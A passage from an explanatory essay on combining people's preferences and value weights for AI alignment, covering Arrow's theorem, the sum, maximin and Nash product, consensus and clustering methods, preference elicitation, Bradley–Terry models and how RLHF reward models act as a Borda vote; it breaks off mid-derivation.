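5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows.

Their example has 23 voters and three options, which we call P, Q and R. Four voters rank them PQR, four PRQ, nine QRP, four RPQ and two RQP. Majorities prefer P to Q (12 to 11), Q to R (13 to 10) and R to P (15 to 8). Majority voting on pairs therefore produces a cycle and violates condition 2.

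The Borda count avoids cycles by giving an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. R wins with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20. But if P drops out, Q beats R by 13 to 10. The group's ranking of Q and R therefore depends on P, which violates condition 4. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that the Borda count satisfies a weaker condition, which lets the result also depend on how many options each voter places between the two being compared. According to Conitzer and colleagues, rules for combining rankings generally have to weaken condition 4 in a way like this to avoid giving a few people complete control or a veto. There are many ways to do this, and they can produce different winners. With the same 23 ballots, one other well-known voting rule elects P and another elects Q.

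### Why utilities help

A and C have exactly opposite rankings, and B is indifferent, so any rule that uses only rankings and treats all households and all plans alike must produce a tie between X and Z. But the utilities show that A gains 8 points from having X instead of Z, while C loses only 6.

The sum avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem because it uses this extra information. It never produces a cycle, because it ranks options by their numerical totals. It follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Its ranking of X and Y depends only on people's utilities for X and Y, so removing Z doesn't change that ranking. It violates condition 4 only because it depends on how much people prefer one option to another, as well as which one they prefer.

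This requires utilities that are cardinal, meaning the sizes of differences matter, and comparable between people. Cardinal utilities alone aren't enough, because if nothing ties A's scale to anyone else's, we can stretch or shift it freely. A's utilities of 9 for X and 5 for Y then mean the same as 100 and 0, or 5.1 and 5. A rule that uses only people's utilities for these two plans therefore has no information about A except that it prefers X, and Arrow's theorem applies again. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) points to Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows cardinal utilities and comparisons between people, as a basis for combining values in AI.

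Publishing the value weights doesn't make the households' utilities comparable, because their common scale still comes from the decision to make each household's weights add up to one.

### Choosing between the sum, maximin and the Nash product

The philosopher John Rawls used a thought experiment much like Harsanyi's impartial observer but, as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, concluded in favour of maximin instead of the sum. Maximin requires comparing only levels, while the sum requires comparing gains and losses.

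The Nash product needs a meaningful zero for each person, usually what they would get if the group reached no agreement, but it doesn't need a common unit. Doubling A's utilities doubles all three products, so Y still wins. The same change would double A's influence on the sum. Adding 10 to C's utilities for every plan changes the products to 540, 375 and 90, so X wins instead. This raises all three sums equally, so their ranking stays the same.

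All three rules belong to one family, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how strongly the rule favours people with low utility:

$$W_\alpha(x) = \sum_i p_i\, \frac{u_i(x)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1(x) = \sum_i p_i \log u_i(x)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the Nash product, because adding logarithms ranks options in the same way as multiplying the original numbers. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin, which picks the option whose lowest utility is highest. With equal person weights, the households' plan changes from X to Y when $\alpha$ is about 0.4, which is a fairly mild concern for the worse off. Person weights still matter at $\alpha = 1$. If A counts twice, the products become 810, 625 and 40, and the plan changes back to X.

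Maximin can accept large losses to other people for a tiny gain to the worst-off person. It would rank a plan worth 2.1 to every household above X, although that plan's total is 6.3 and X's is 16. The sum has the opposite weakness, because a large enough gain to A outweighs any loss to C. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) derives both rules from four shared conditions, including unanimity and equal treatment of people, plus a fifth condition about consistency that takes a different form for each rule.

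Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people find the sum or the Nash product more reasonable. Online participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback, and chose the "best compromise" among three proposals affecting three groups. In one scenario, a proposal saved every group $51 per medical visit, while another saved one group $1 and the other two $101 each. The unequal proposal has the higher sum (203 to 153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201). When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher Nash product. Moore and colleagues also report earlier experiments in which people preferred the sum to maximin, so people don't seem to favour equality regardless of how much it reduces the total benefit.

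This is some evidence for the Nash product, but a utilitarian could explain it too. Someone who thinks that the first $50 matters more to a patient than the next $50 could choose the equal proposal because it produces more total welfare. The experiment can't easily separate this view from a concern for fairness, because maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms. The choice of rule also mattered less often than one might expect from the debate. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios built from three possible outcome levels, and in about 17% of scenarios with random outcomes.

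### Averaging the weights instead

A designer could also average the households' value weights and then choose the best plan for the resulting "average household". The average weights are 0.533 on cost and 0.467 on carbon, so X is worth 5.33, Y is worth 5 and Z is worth 4.67. These are exactly a third of the totals, because adding up utilities blends the weights, as described earlier. With $n$ stakeholders who all count equally,

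$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k w_{ik}\, g_k(x) = \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{ik}\Big)\, g_k(x)$$

so averaging the weights always gives the same choice as adding the utilities. The proof requires linear utilities, equal person weights and a shared grounding, meaning that everyone gives each plan the same scores. A weighted average would deal with unequal person weights, but the other two conditions are harder to do without.

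A designer who keeps only the average weights is also limited to the sum, because maximin and the Nash product can choose differently for groups with the same average. For example, three identical households that each put 0.533 on cost have the same average as A, B and C. All three rules choose X for the identical households, since each household gets 5.33 from it. For A, B and C, maximin and the Nash product choose Y.

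Averaging can fail when people score the options differently. Suppose C gives plan Y a 7 for carbon, while A and B still give it 5. C's utility for Y rises to 6.6, and the total for Y becomes 16.6, which beats X. Averaging the weights and the scores separately gives Y only 5.31, which loses to X at 5.33. Separate averages don't capture the fact that C both scores Y highest on carbon and cares most about carbon. In general, the error for each value is the covariance between people's weights and their scores.

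If the households disagree about how much carbon Y saves, the designer can measure it and use one score for everyone. That doesn't work if they disagree about what a value means. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. Averaging keeps security first but may give it a meaning that neither accepts. If their security scores are exactly opposite, the average is zero for every gun policy, so the outcome depends on the values they care about less. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value into two, such as public and private security, or combining people's scores only when they are reasonably close.

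### A consensus close to everyone

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a more general method that combines both scores and priorities. They treat a person's value system as a list of numbers and look for the consensus list that is closest to everyone's:

$$U_p(T) = \Big(\sum_i p_i \sum_j |t_{ij} - T_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in stakeholder $i$'s list and $T_j$ is the corresponding number in the consensus. As before, $p_i$ is a person weight, and $p$ without a subscript is an exponent the designer chooses. The method minimises this distance twice, once for the scores and once for the priorities. Statisticians call this problem $\ell_p$-regression.

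A higher exponent makes large disagreements count for more. With $p = 1$, the consensus is the median, so extreme views have little effect. With $p = 2$, it is the mean. With $p = \infty$, only the largest disagreement matters, so the consensus lies halfway between the two most extreme people. The households' cost weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give these results:

| Exponent | Consensus cost weight | Consensus if A reports 1.0 instead of 0.9 | Plan chosen with A at 0.9 |
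|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | X, Y and Z tie |
| $p = 2$ | 0.533 | 0.567 | X |
| $p = \infty$ | 0.55 | 0.6 | X |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p = 1$ utilitarian and $p = \infty$ egalitarian. These labels describe distances between value systems, so they can mislead a designer who cares about how well people do under the chosen plan. For the households, $p = 2$ is the setting that matches the utilitarian sum. The egalitarian consensus of 0.55 is equally far from A and C, but it selects A's favourite plan, X, which leaves C 6 points worse off than Z would. Maximin would select Y. To address this problem, Abia and colleagues propose a principle they call minimal decision divergence, which compares value systems by the decisions they lead to and looks for a consensus whose decisions stay close to those of the individuals.

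*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policy options and explained their choices in writing. Other researchers had used the answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values and which values the resident considered relevant to each option. For the 795 residents, cost-effectiveness tied for first with "nature and landscape" at $p = 1$. It ranked first alone at exponents from 2 to 10, and all five values tied at $p = \infty$.

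The consensus on which values were relevant to which options was even less useful at $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$. A resident's entry was 1 if a value was relevant to an option and 0 if it wasn't. The most common link, between leadership and a policy of letting the municipality take charge, appeared for only 45.2% of residents. Since no link had a majority, $p = 1$ produced a table of zeros. With $p = \infty$, every entry was 0.5, halfway between the yes and no answers. Neither table distinguishes between the policies. With $p = 2$, each entry was the mean, which preserved the percentage of residents who made that link.

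Their second case used the European Values Study, a large survey, to compare religiosity with permissiveness in 34 countries. Each country's weight on religiosity was the share of its people who considered religion important. With countries weighted by population, the consensus weight on religiosity was 0.444 at $p = 1$, 0.495 at $p = 2$, 0.521 at $p = 3$ and 0.580 at $p = \infty$. The preferred value therefore changed from permissiveness to religiosity between $p = 2$ and $p = 3$, with the same survey data. The result at $p = \infty$ is the midpoint between the highest weight, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. The other countries have no effect on it, and neither does population, because person weights drop out of the formula.

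In the Dutch case, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that raising the exponent from $p = 1$ to $p = \infty$ reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking of a value and the consensus from three places to two, but increased the average gap by up to 8%. For the table of relevant values, the largest gap halved but the average gap grew sevenfold. The researchers recommend that decision-makers examine this trade-off in their own data before choosing an exponent, because the same exponent can have different effects in different datasets.

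### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus can end up representing nobody, especially when people fall into distinct groups. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* therefore proposes a method that can produce several. Each person has an agent that holds their scores and value weights, along with two confidence bounds that limit how far an agreement may move from each. The method has five steps:

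1. Agents form links if the distance between their value systems is within both agents' bounds.
2. Each agent moves its current position towards those of its linked neighbours, and also back towards its own original value system. The second movement is a gradient step, meaning a small step in the direction that increases the agent's satisfaction fastest.
3. If a move produces impossible numbers, such as weights that don't add up to one, the agent goes to the nearest possible position.
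4. Agents drop links to neighbours that are now too far away and may add links to others that have come close enough.
5. The gradient steps shrink over time until the agents in each connected group settle on the same value system.

No central server has to collect everyone's data. The weights aren't hidden from an agent's neighbours, however, because every agent starts at its own true position. For the value weights, an agent's satisfaction with a proposed set of weights $\omega$ is

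$$s_i(\omega) = -\sum_k \left(\frac{\omega_k - w_{ik}}{1 - w_{ik}}\right)^2$$

Each group settles on the weights that maximise its members' total satisfaction. The denominator makes people less willing to compromise on a value they care about a lot, and gives people with lopsided priorities more influence. Moving the agreement away from A's weights reduces A's satisfaction about thirteen times as much as moving it the same distance from B's weights reduces B's. This acts like a large person weight for A, though nobody has argued that A deserves one.

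An agent can also end up further from its original weights than its own bound allows, because the rule for keeping a link compares only two neighbours' current positions. If each household's bound allows a difference of 0.45 in cost weight, household A can link to B, and B to C, even though A and C start 0.7 apart. All three can then settle on a cost weight of about 0.74, which is 0.54 from C's original weight and so outside C's bound.

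The first case study used the same Dutch consultation, this time with 876 residents. The researchers set everyone's bounds at a quartile of the distances between residents, or at the largest distance. The lowest quartile produced 45 groups, many containing one person, while the median produced eight, the upper quartile three, and the largest distance one. The researchers preferred the median because its eight groups satisfied residents nearly as well as the 45 did, with far fewer agreements. The eight groups ranked the policies very differently. For example, making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group and last in another.

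The second case study used 2017 data from the European Values Study for 36 countries. The lowest quartile produced eleven groups, the median two and the upper quartile one. When there were two groups, one contained most of the Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. These countries weren't making a joint decision, so the study shows how the method sorts value systems but not whether it leads to better policies.

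In both studies, people were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus from the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Much of that improvement is automatic because satisfaction is defined as closeness to one's own value system. Putting every resident in a separate group would give a perfect score without any agreement between residents. The researchers also chose the bounds themselves, so the studies don't show how far real residents are willing to compromise.

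Both methods also assume that people report honestly. If C reported a cost weight of 0 instead of 0.2, the mean would fall from 0.533 to 0.467, and the chosen plan would change from X to Z, C's favourite. The decentralised method may encourage exaggeration even more, because more lopsided weights have more influence on the agreement.

### When grouping helps

Grouping is most useful when each group can have its own policy. If the households' bounds allow a difference of only 0.35 in cost weight, A stays alone, while B and C settle on a cost weight of about 0.27. A then chooses X, and B and C choose Z. If the building can run two plans, the households get 9, 5 and 8, a total of 22, compared with at most 16 under any single plan.

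If the building has one heating system and can run only one plan, grouping only turns a disagreement among three households into one between two groups. Giving each group one vote produces a tie between X and Z. Giving each household one vote makes Z win by two to one, although Z has the lowest sum, minimum and product of utilities of the three plans. B's vote counts towards Z even though B is indifferent, because the grouping has replaced B's weights with a compromise close to C's. Neither group chooses Y, although both maximin and the Nash product do. For a decision that binds everyone, the designer would do better to apply maximin, the Nash product or the sum to the households' individual utilities.

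*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* suggests that the Dutch municipality could offer different policies in different areas if each area had a large majority from one group. This could work for letting residents generate their own energy, because one district can allow it even if another doesn't. But becoming an energy provider for the rest of the country is a decision for the whole municipality, so it would also apply to the group that ranks this option last.

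## What can be learned about hidden weights from people's choices?

Now suppose the households' weights are hidden but everyone answers honestly. The designer asks them to choose between plans, since people can do this without knowing their own weights. Plan Y again has its original scores of 5.5 and 5.5. As before, a household that picks X over Y must have a cost weight above 0.55, and one that picks Y over Z must have one above 0.45.

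These comparisons sort households into three bands by cost weight. Those below 0.45 like Z best, those between 0.45 and 0.55 like Y best, and those above 0.55 like X best. A, B and C fall into different bands, but a household with a weight of 0.56 gives the same answers as A, whose weight is 0.9. These bands are too coarse for a designer who wants the plan with the largest total. They show only that the three cost weights add up to between 1 and 2, so any of the three plans could still be the best.

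### Choosing the next question

The designer can narrow a band by inventing a plan and asking the household to choose between it and X. Compared with X, a plan with scores of (9, 3) gives up one point of cost saving and gains three points of carbon saving. A household with a cost weight of $w$ prefers X only if $w > 3(1-w)$, or $w > 0.75$. Household A keeps X, while the household with a cost weight of 0.56 switches. If the new plan gains $r$ points of carbon saving for each point of cost saving it gives up, the threshold is $r/(1+r)$, so the designer can set it anywhere between 0 and 1. Each answer can halve the band, so seven well-chosen questions are enough to locate a weight to within 0.01.

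*Preference Identification* (2018) gives fairly general conditions under which enough choices between pairs of options reveal a person's preferences as precisely as the researcher likes. One condition is that the preferences respect some order known in advance, for example that more of every good is better.

Choosing each question in light of the earlier answers is called active query selection. The designer needs to know the weights only precisely enough to identify the best plan. Suppose A also prefers X to a plan with scores of (9, 7), which means its cost weight is above 0.875. C prefers Z to (3, 9) but prefers (7, 9) to Z, so its cost weight is between 0.125 and 0.25. After these four extra questions, the three cost weights add up to between 1.45 and 1.8. Z can no longer be the best plan, since it wins only when the total is below 1.35. Choosing Y could leave the group at most 1.5 points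 short of the best plan, and choosing X at most 2, so the designer might reasonably stop there. A drawback of using invented plans is that people may not think carefully about options they can't have.

### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when the two are close. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by making the probability of a choice depend on the difference in utility:

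$$P(i \text{ picks } x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how consistent the person's choices are. At $\beta = 0$ they are random, and as $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rare. With $\beta = 1$, household A picks X over Y about 97% of the time, while a household with a cost weight of 0.56 does so about 52% of the time. Repeating the question can therefore distinguish two households that would give identical answers if they never made mistakes.

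This works only if the designer knows $\beta$, because a household with a cost weight of 0.56 and a $\beta$ of 35 also picks X over Y 97% of the time. The designer can tell the two households apart by asking them to choose between X and the plan with scores of (9, 3). Household A picks X about 65% of the time, and the other household almost never does.

The designer usually estimates the weights by finding those that make the observed choices most probable. With few choices, this can give extreme results. If A picks X over Y once and the designer knows nothing else, the best-fitting cost weight is 1, because raising the weight always makes that choice more probable.

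Developers of language models use the same formula to learn from many people at once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026) explain that the standard method fits a single score for each response to everyone's comparisons and treats disagreement as noise. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. If the three households answer without mistakes, Y beats both X and Z by two to one and comes first. Raising C's cost weight from 0.2 to 0.3 would give X the highest total, but no household's ranking would change, so the fitted scores would still put Y first. The next section covers how much this can reduce welfare.

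### Learning from behaviour

Sometimes the designer has only a record of what people did. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with this behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. A typical method starts with an initial guess of the weights, computes the best behaviour under them, and adjusts the weights until that behaviour is similar to what the person did.

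In their paper on learning the values of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this problem has no unique solution, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The driver described earlier, who took the slower highway and saved fuel, could have put any weight from 0 to about 0.73 on efficiency. If the scores are unknown too, the driver might not care about anything, in which case every route would be optimal. Researchers choose among the explanations by adding a criterion, such as the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

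Weights are harder to infer when values are correlated, as in the simulation of route choice in Shanghai that the same paper uses. If the routes that save time usually also save fuel, a driver's choices reveal little about which of the two she wanted. The method also assumes that people choose what is best for them. Someone who drives to work out of habit would look like someone who cares a lot about speed.

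Asking people to compare options can fill some of these gaps. In their later paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that rewards learned from behaviour may separate the best behaviour from the rest but fail to rank the rest. A designer who asks people to compare two mediocre routes gets information that a good driver's trips would never provide.

### One answer from each person

The datasets used to train language models often contain very few answers from each person and no record of who gave them, so the designer can learn only about the population. Suppose half of an assistant's users strongly prefer formal replies and half strongly prefer informal ones. If they choose between a formal and an informal reply, they will split evenly. They would also split evenly if nobody cared about formality and everyone picked at random. But a very formal reply would annoy half the users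 in the first case and nobody in the second.

This matters to a designer who cares about how welfare is distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same total value, but the first has a higher Nash product. With only one comparison per person, the designer can't tell which response is which.

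Value weights are less vulnerable to this problem because they can't be negative. A vote between X and Z is a tie whether every household puts 0.5 on cost or half put 1 and the other half put 0. But in a vote between X and the plan that scores (9, 3), no household picks X in the first case and half do in the second. A designer with many households could ask each one a single question and vary the threshold between households to learn what share of them lies above each threshold. The ambiguity returns when people want opposite things from the same feature, as they do with formality, or when everyone gets the same question.

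Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study the general case, in which weights can be positive or negative. They describe each person by a list of weights $\theta$, scaled to have length one, and assume that people answer without mistakes. They also assume that the designer can find two options that differ in any direction $q$, meaning any combination of more of some features and less of others. If $Q(q)$ is the share of people who prefer the option that lies in direction $q$ from the other, the average weights are

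$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\, Q(q)\, q \,\big]$$

where the questions are random and $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features. The formula works because, over many random questions, the directions that a person prefers average out to a multiple of that person's own weights. One answer per person is therefore enough to maximise the sum of utilities, which depends only on the average weights. But it doesn't reveal how far people's weights are spread around that average. A population split over formality and another split over length would both divide evenly on every question.

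Scaling each list to length one also affects how much each person counts. Household B's influence relative to household A's is about 1.3 times what it would be if the weights were scaled to add up to one.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. This seems to contradict the result of Ge and colleagues, which assumes a fixed length for everyone's weights. Without that assumption, the share of people who choose an option doesn't determine the average strength of their preferences. Suppose that people make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$. If half of them gain 4 points from one option over another and half lose 1, about 62.5% will choose it, and the average gain is 1.5. If everyone gains 0.51, about the same share will choose it, but the average gain is about a third as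 large.

Pooled comparisons still put some limits on what people's preferences could be. The share of people who like X best can't be larger than the share who prefer X to Y. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) derives a bound of this kind, but it also cites a proof that pooled comparisons can't reveal the full set of rankings in the population.

### Asking for slightly more

Asking each person a second question helps because the designer can see whether the two answers match. People who strongly prefer either formal or informal replies will choose the same style both times, while people who don't care will give matching answers only half the time. The designer doesn't have to know who anyone is, but must record which two answers came from the same person.

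Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, under the same assumptions as before. Estimating the distribution's finer details takes more people. One question per person is also enough if it asks whether the person strongly prefers one option, for almost any definition of "strongly". The designer then has to control both the size and the direction of the difference between the options.

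Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study people whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the subtitle, they call for "ternary preferences", which involve three options instead of two. According to Halpern and colleagues, the result shows that two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions. The two descriptions are close, since ranking three options involves more than one comparison.

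In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) ask whether a designer can learn which options appeal to the same people. They assume that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population, and prove that comparisons between two options cannot reveal the correlations, however many people answer, while asking people to pick the best of three can. An old example about buses shows why. Suppose half the population prefers red buses to blue ones, and half prefers red buses from company A to red buses from company B. Every comparison between two buses splits evenly. When all three are available, half the people should still choose blue, but a model that treats the three as unrelated predicts only a third. In the energy example, offering three plans at once would show whether people who like one low-carbon plan tend to like another.

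### How long people take to answer

Response times might show how strong a preference is without extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and decides when the balance reaches an upper or lower limit. The evidence drifts faster towards the better option when the difference in utility is larger, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. For example, if the limits are 1 and −1, someone with a utility difference of 3 takes about a third as long on average as someone who is indifferent.

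Echenique and colleagues convert each response time into a number, give it a plus or minus sign depending on the choice, and average the results. They prove that this average approaches the population's true average preference as more people answer, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. The method estimates the limits from the same response times, so they don't have to be known in advance. In simulations and on an existing dataset about choices between earlier and later rewards, it did as well as a method that was given the limits. A method that used only the choices stopped improving as the data grew, because its error came from ignoring differences between people.

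The main weakness is that everyone must share the same limits, and so be equally cautious. Otherwise, a careful person with a strong preference could look indifferent. The researchers discuss adjustments for this and for the time people spend reading. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way to compare how much different people care, but the comparison assumes that a quick answer means the same thing for everyone. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, though they would be easy to record.

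### Learning the weights of a whole society

The methods so far mostly take the scores as given. The 2026 paper on societies by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learns both the scores and the weights, and trains AI systems to act on them. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, asks each person to compare pairs of trajectories, which are records of everything that happened in one run of a task. A person says which trajectory serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. Asking these questions separately helps to tell differences in weights from differences in scores. The algorithm works as follows:

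1. It uses an initial set of answers to fit one shared set of scores and several clusters of people. Each cluster has its own value weights.
2. A learning agent acts in the environment using the weights of a randomly chosen cluster, and the algorithm stores what happens.
3. At regular intervals, a random group of people compares pairs of trajectories from this stored experience. The questions are therefore about behaviour that the agent might really produce.
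4. The algorithm moves each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their answers. It then adjusts the scores and weights to fit the answers better.
5. The agent continues to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that takes the weights as an input. Entering a cluster's weights gives the policy for that cluster.

The algorithm looks for clusters that predict their members' preferences well and differ clearly from one another. It prioritizes accurate scores because wrong scores would make the weights misleading.

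It was tested on simulated people in two environments. In the first, firefighters balance professionalism against "proximity", which means saving lives at all costs. The 15 simulated people had five different sets of weights among them. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, and 28 people had 14 sets of weights among them. The method was compared with an earlier version that didn't ask new questions during training, and with PbMORL, which learns policies for many possible weights but doesn't look for groups. The table gives averages over ten runs.

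| | Earlier version | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: preferences predicted correctly | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: largest loss of utility | 46.7 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| Car: preferences predicted correctly | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: largest loss of utility | 18.6 | 1.78 | 1.52 |

The loss compares the clusters' policies with the best ones available. The earlier version predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences correctly but still produced very bad policies, so a good fit to people's answers doesn't guarantee good behaviour. SVSL-P did best on both measures, although its lead over PbMORL in the car environment was small. It found four clusters in 80% of the firefighter runs and five in the rest. In the car runs, it found between four and six. Sometimes two of its clusters had different weights but led to the same policy.

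Real people would be harder to learn from than the simulated people, who had linear utilities and a common understanding of each value, as the algorithm assumes. Each simulated person also supplied 300 answers for initial training in the firefighter environment and 400 in the car environment, not counting any questions asked later in training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will require fewer questions.

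Researchers working on personalising language models try to reduce this burden. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that represent each user's reward as a weighted combination of shared components and estimate the weights from a few comparisons. They also report concerns that personalisation could reinforce users' existing views.

### Preparing for every possible weight

The designer can also leave the weights unknown during training and prepare a coverage set, which is a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible set of weights. X, Y and Z form a coverage set for the households, because X is best above 0.55, Z is best below 0.45 and Y is best in between. The 14 sets of weights in the car experiment came from a similar procedure, in which the researchers trained a policy that accepts any weights and kept the weights that produced the best trade-offs found.

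Users can then look at what each policy does and choose one without stating a weight. They can also change their minds later without new training. But the set may take a lot of computation to find, and it grows as values are added, which makes choosing harder. Designers can reduce this work by including only policies that are best for some weighted sum of the values, but this would leave out a balanced plan like the earlier version of Y with scores of 4.5 and 4.5, which some people might want.

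In the car experiment, PbMORL's policies for 28 evenly spaced sets of weights had a largest loss of 1.10, slightly less than the 1.15 for all the sets of weights that SVSL-P considered. Covering the range of possible weights therefore worked about as well as learning the groups. With either approach, households that share one heating system still need a rule for combining their preferences.

### A food-donation service

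WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, applied preference learning at 412 Food Rescue, an organisation in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to groups that serve people in need. Somebody has to decide which group receives each donation, and the nearest group is often not the one that needs it most.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty and how recently they had received food. A computer model learned each participant's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then choose the model that represented them better. For each new donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants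 also said how much they thought each group's votes should count, which kept the person weights separate from the value weights.

Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved the perceived fairness of the decisions and the distribution of food. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff made decisions. The study involved a small number of people who had time to take part, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not that it would work for a whole city. Because the models' votes were rankings, the system ignored how strongly each participant felt about a particular donation.

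### Do people have stable weights?

All these methods assume that people have weights to find. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) questions this for hard moral choices. It analyzes 20 interviews in which each participant made three choices about who should receive a kidney, and it finds several kinds of evidence in their language that they felt torn. The sample was small. The choices were also unusually difficult, so people may be more settled about energy plans.

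The paper also gives a mathematical example in which a simple model fits every comparison perfectly but selects a rule almost as bad as the worst one available. The selected rule has a loss of $1/2 - 2\epsilon$ and the worst rule has a loss of $1/2 + 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as we like. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the losses are 0.48 and 0.52. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model already fits them.

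Forcing people to choose can also make them appear to disagree when they don't. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from cases where someone had no clear preference but had to pick an option. Household B is indifferent between X and Z, so the designer would learn nothing from its forced choice. Offering "no preference" as an answer helps, and the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accepts it.

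Designers can check whether people's answers are stable by repeating some questions after a few days or asking them in a different form. If the answers change at random, a model that allows for mistakes may be adequate. If they depend on the wording, or on whether the designer asks people what they prefer or observes what they choose, there may be no single set of weights behind them. People may also work out their priorities as they answer, in which case later answers could deserve more trust than earlier ones.

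Suppose household B's answers imply a cost weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how the designer asks. Even if the designer knows A's and C's weights exactly, the sum of the cost weights could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.7. Y has the largest total for most of that range, but X does above 1.65. Asking B more questions won't settle the choice if B has no more precise weight to report.

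## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are seen?

Suppose 100 people vote between two options, G and H. For 51 of them, G is worth 0.51 and H is worth 0.49, so they barely care which one wins. For the other 49, G is worth nothing and H is worth 1. Majority rule picks G, which gives the group 51 × 0.51, or about 26 units of welfare. H would have given it about 74, which is 2.8 times as much.

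Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in 2006 and called it distortion. Let $f$ be a rule that sees only how people rank the options, and let $W$ be the sum of everyone's utilities. The distortion of $f$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{u}\ \frac{\max_x W(x)}{W(f(\succ_u))}$$

where $\succ_u$ stands for the rankings that the utilities $u$ produce. The supremum means that we look for the utilities that make the rule do worst. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option. If each person's utilities for two options add up to one, majority rule has a distortion of 3. It comes close to this when just over half of the people hardly care and the rest care only about the losing option.

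More options make the problem worse. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) reports that with $m$ options, every rule that uses only rankings and makes no random choices has a distortion of at least order $m^2$. Plurality, which picks the option with the most first-place votes, matches this bound. Its winner gets at least $1/m$ of the first-place votes, and each person's top choice is worth at least $1/m$ to them, so the winner's welfare is at least $1/m^2$ of the most the group could have. Rules that choose at random can reduce the distortion to roughly $\sqrt{m}$.

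The Borda count has infinite distortion. Suppose half of the voters rank four options P, R, S, Q and half rank them Q, R, S, P. R wins although nobody ranks it first, so if everyone cares only about their favourite, the winner is worth nothing to anybody.

The three households are much better off because the designer knows the plans' scores. Their rankings show that their cost weights add up to between 1 and 2, so neither X nor Z can be worth more than 20 in total. Y is worth 16.5, so the best plan is worth at most 1.21 times as much as Y. In the earlier case where C's cost weight is 0.3 and comparisons wrongly favour Y, the group loses only 3% of its welfare.

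### The vote inside a reward model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference policy, which is how it behaved before this training. Although nobody intends it, fitting one score to the answers of people who disagree amounts to holding a vote.

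As mentioned earlier, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count if every response can have any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take one prompt and unlimited comparisons, and choose the scores $r$ that make people's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which gives

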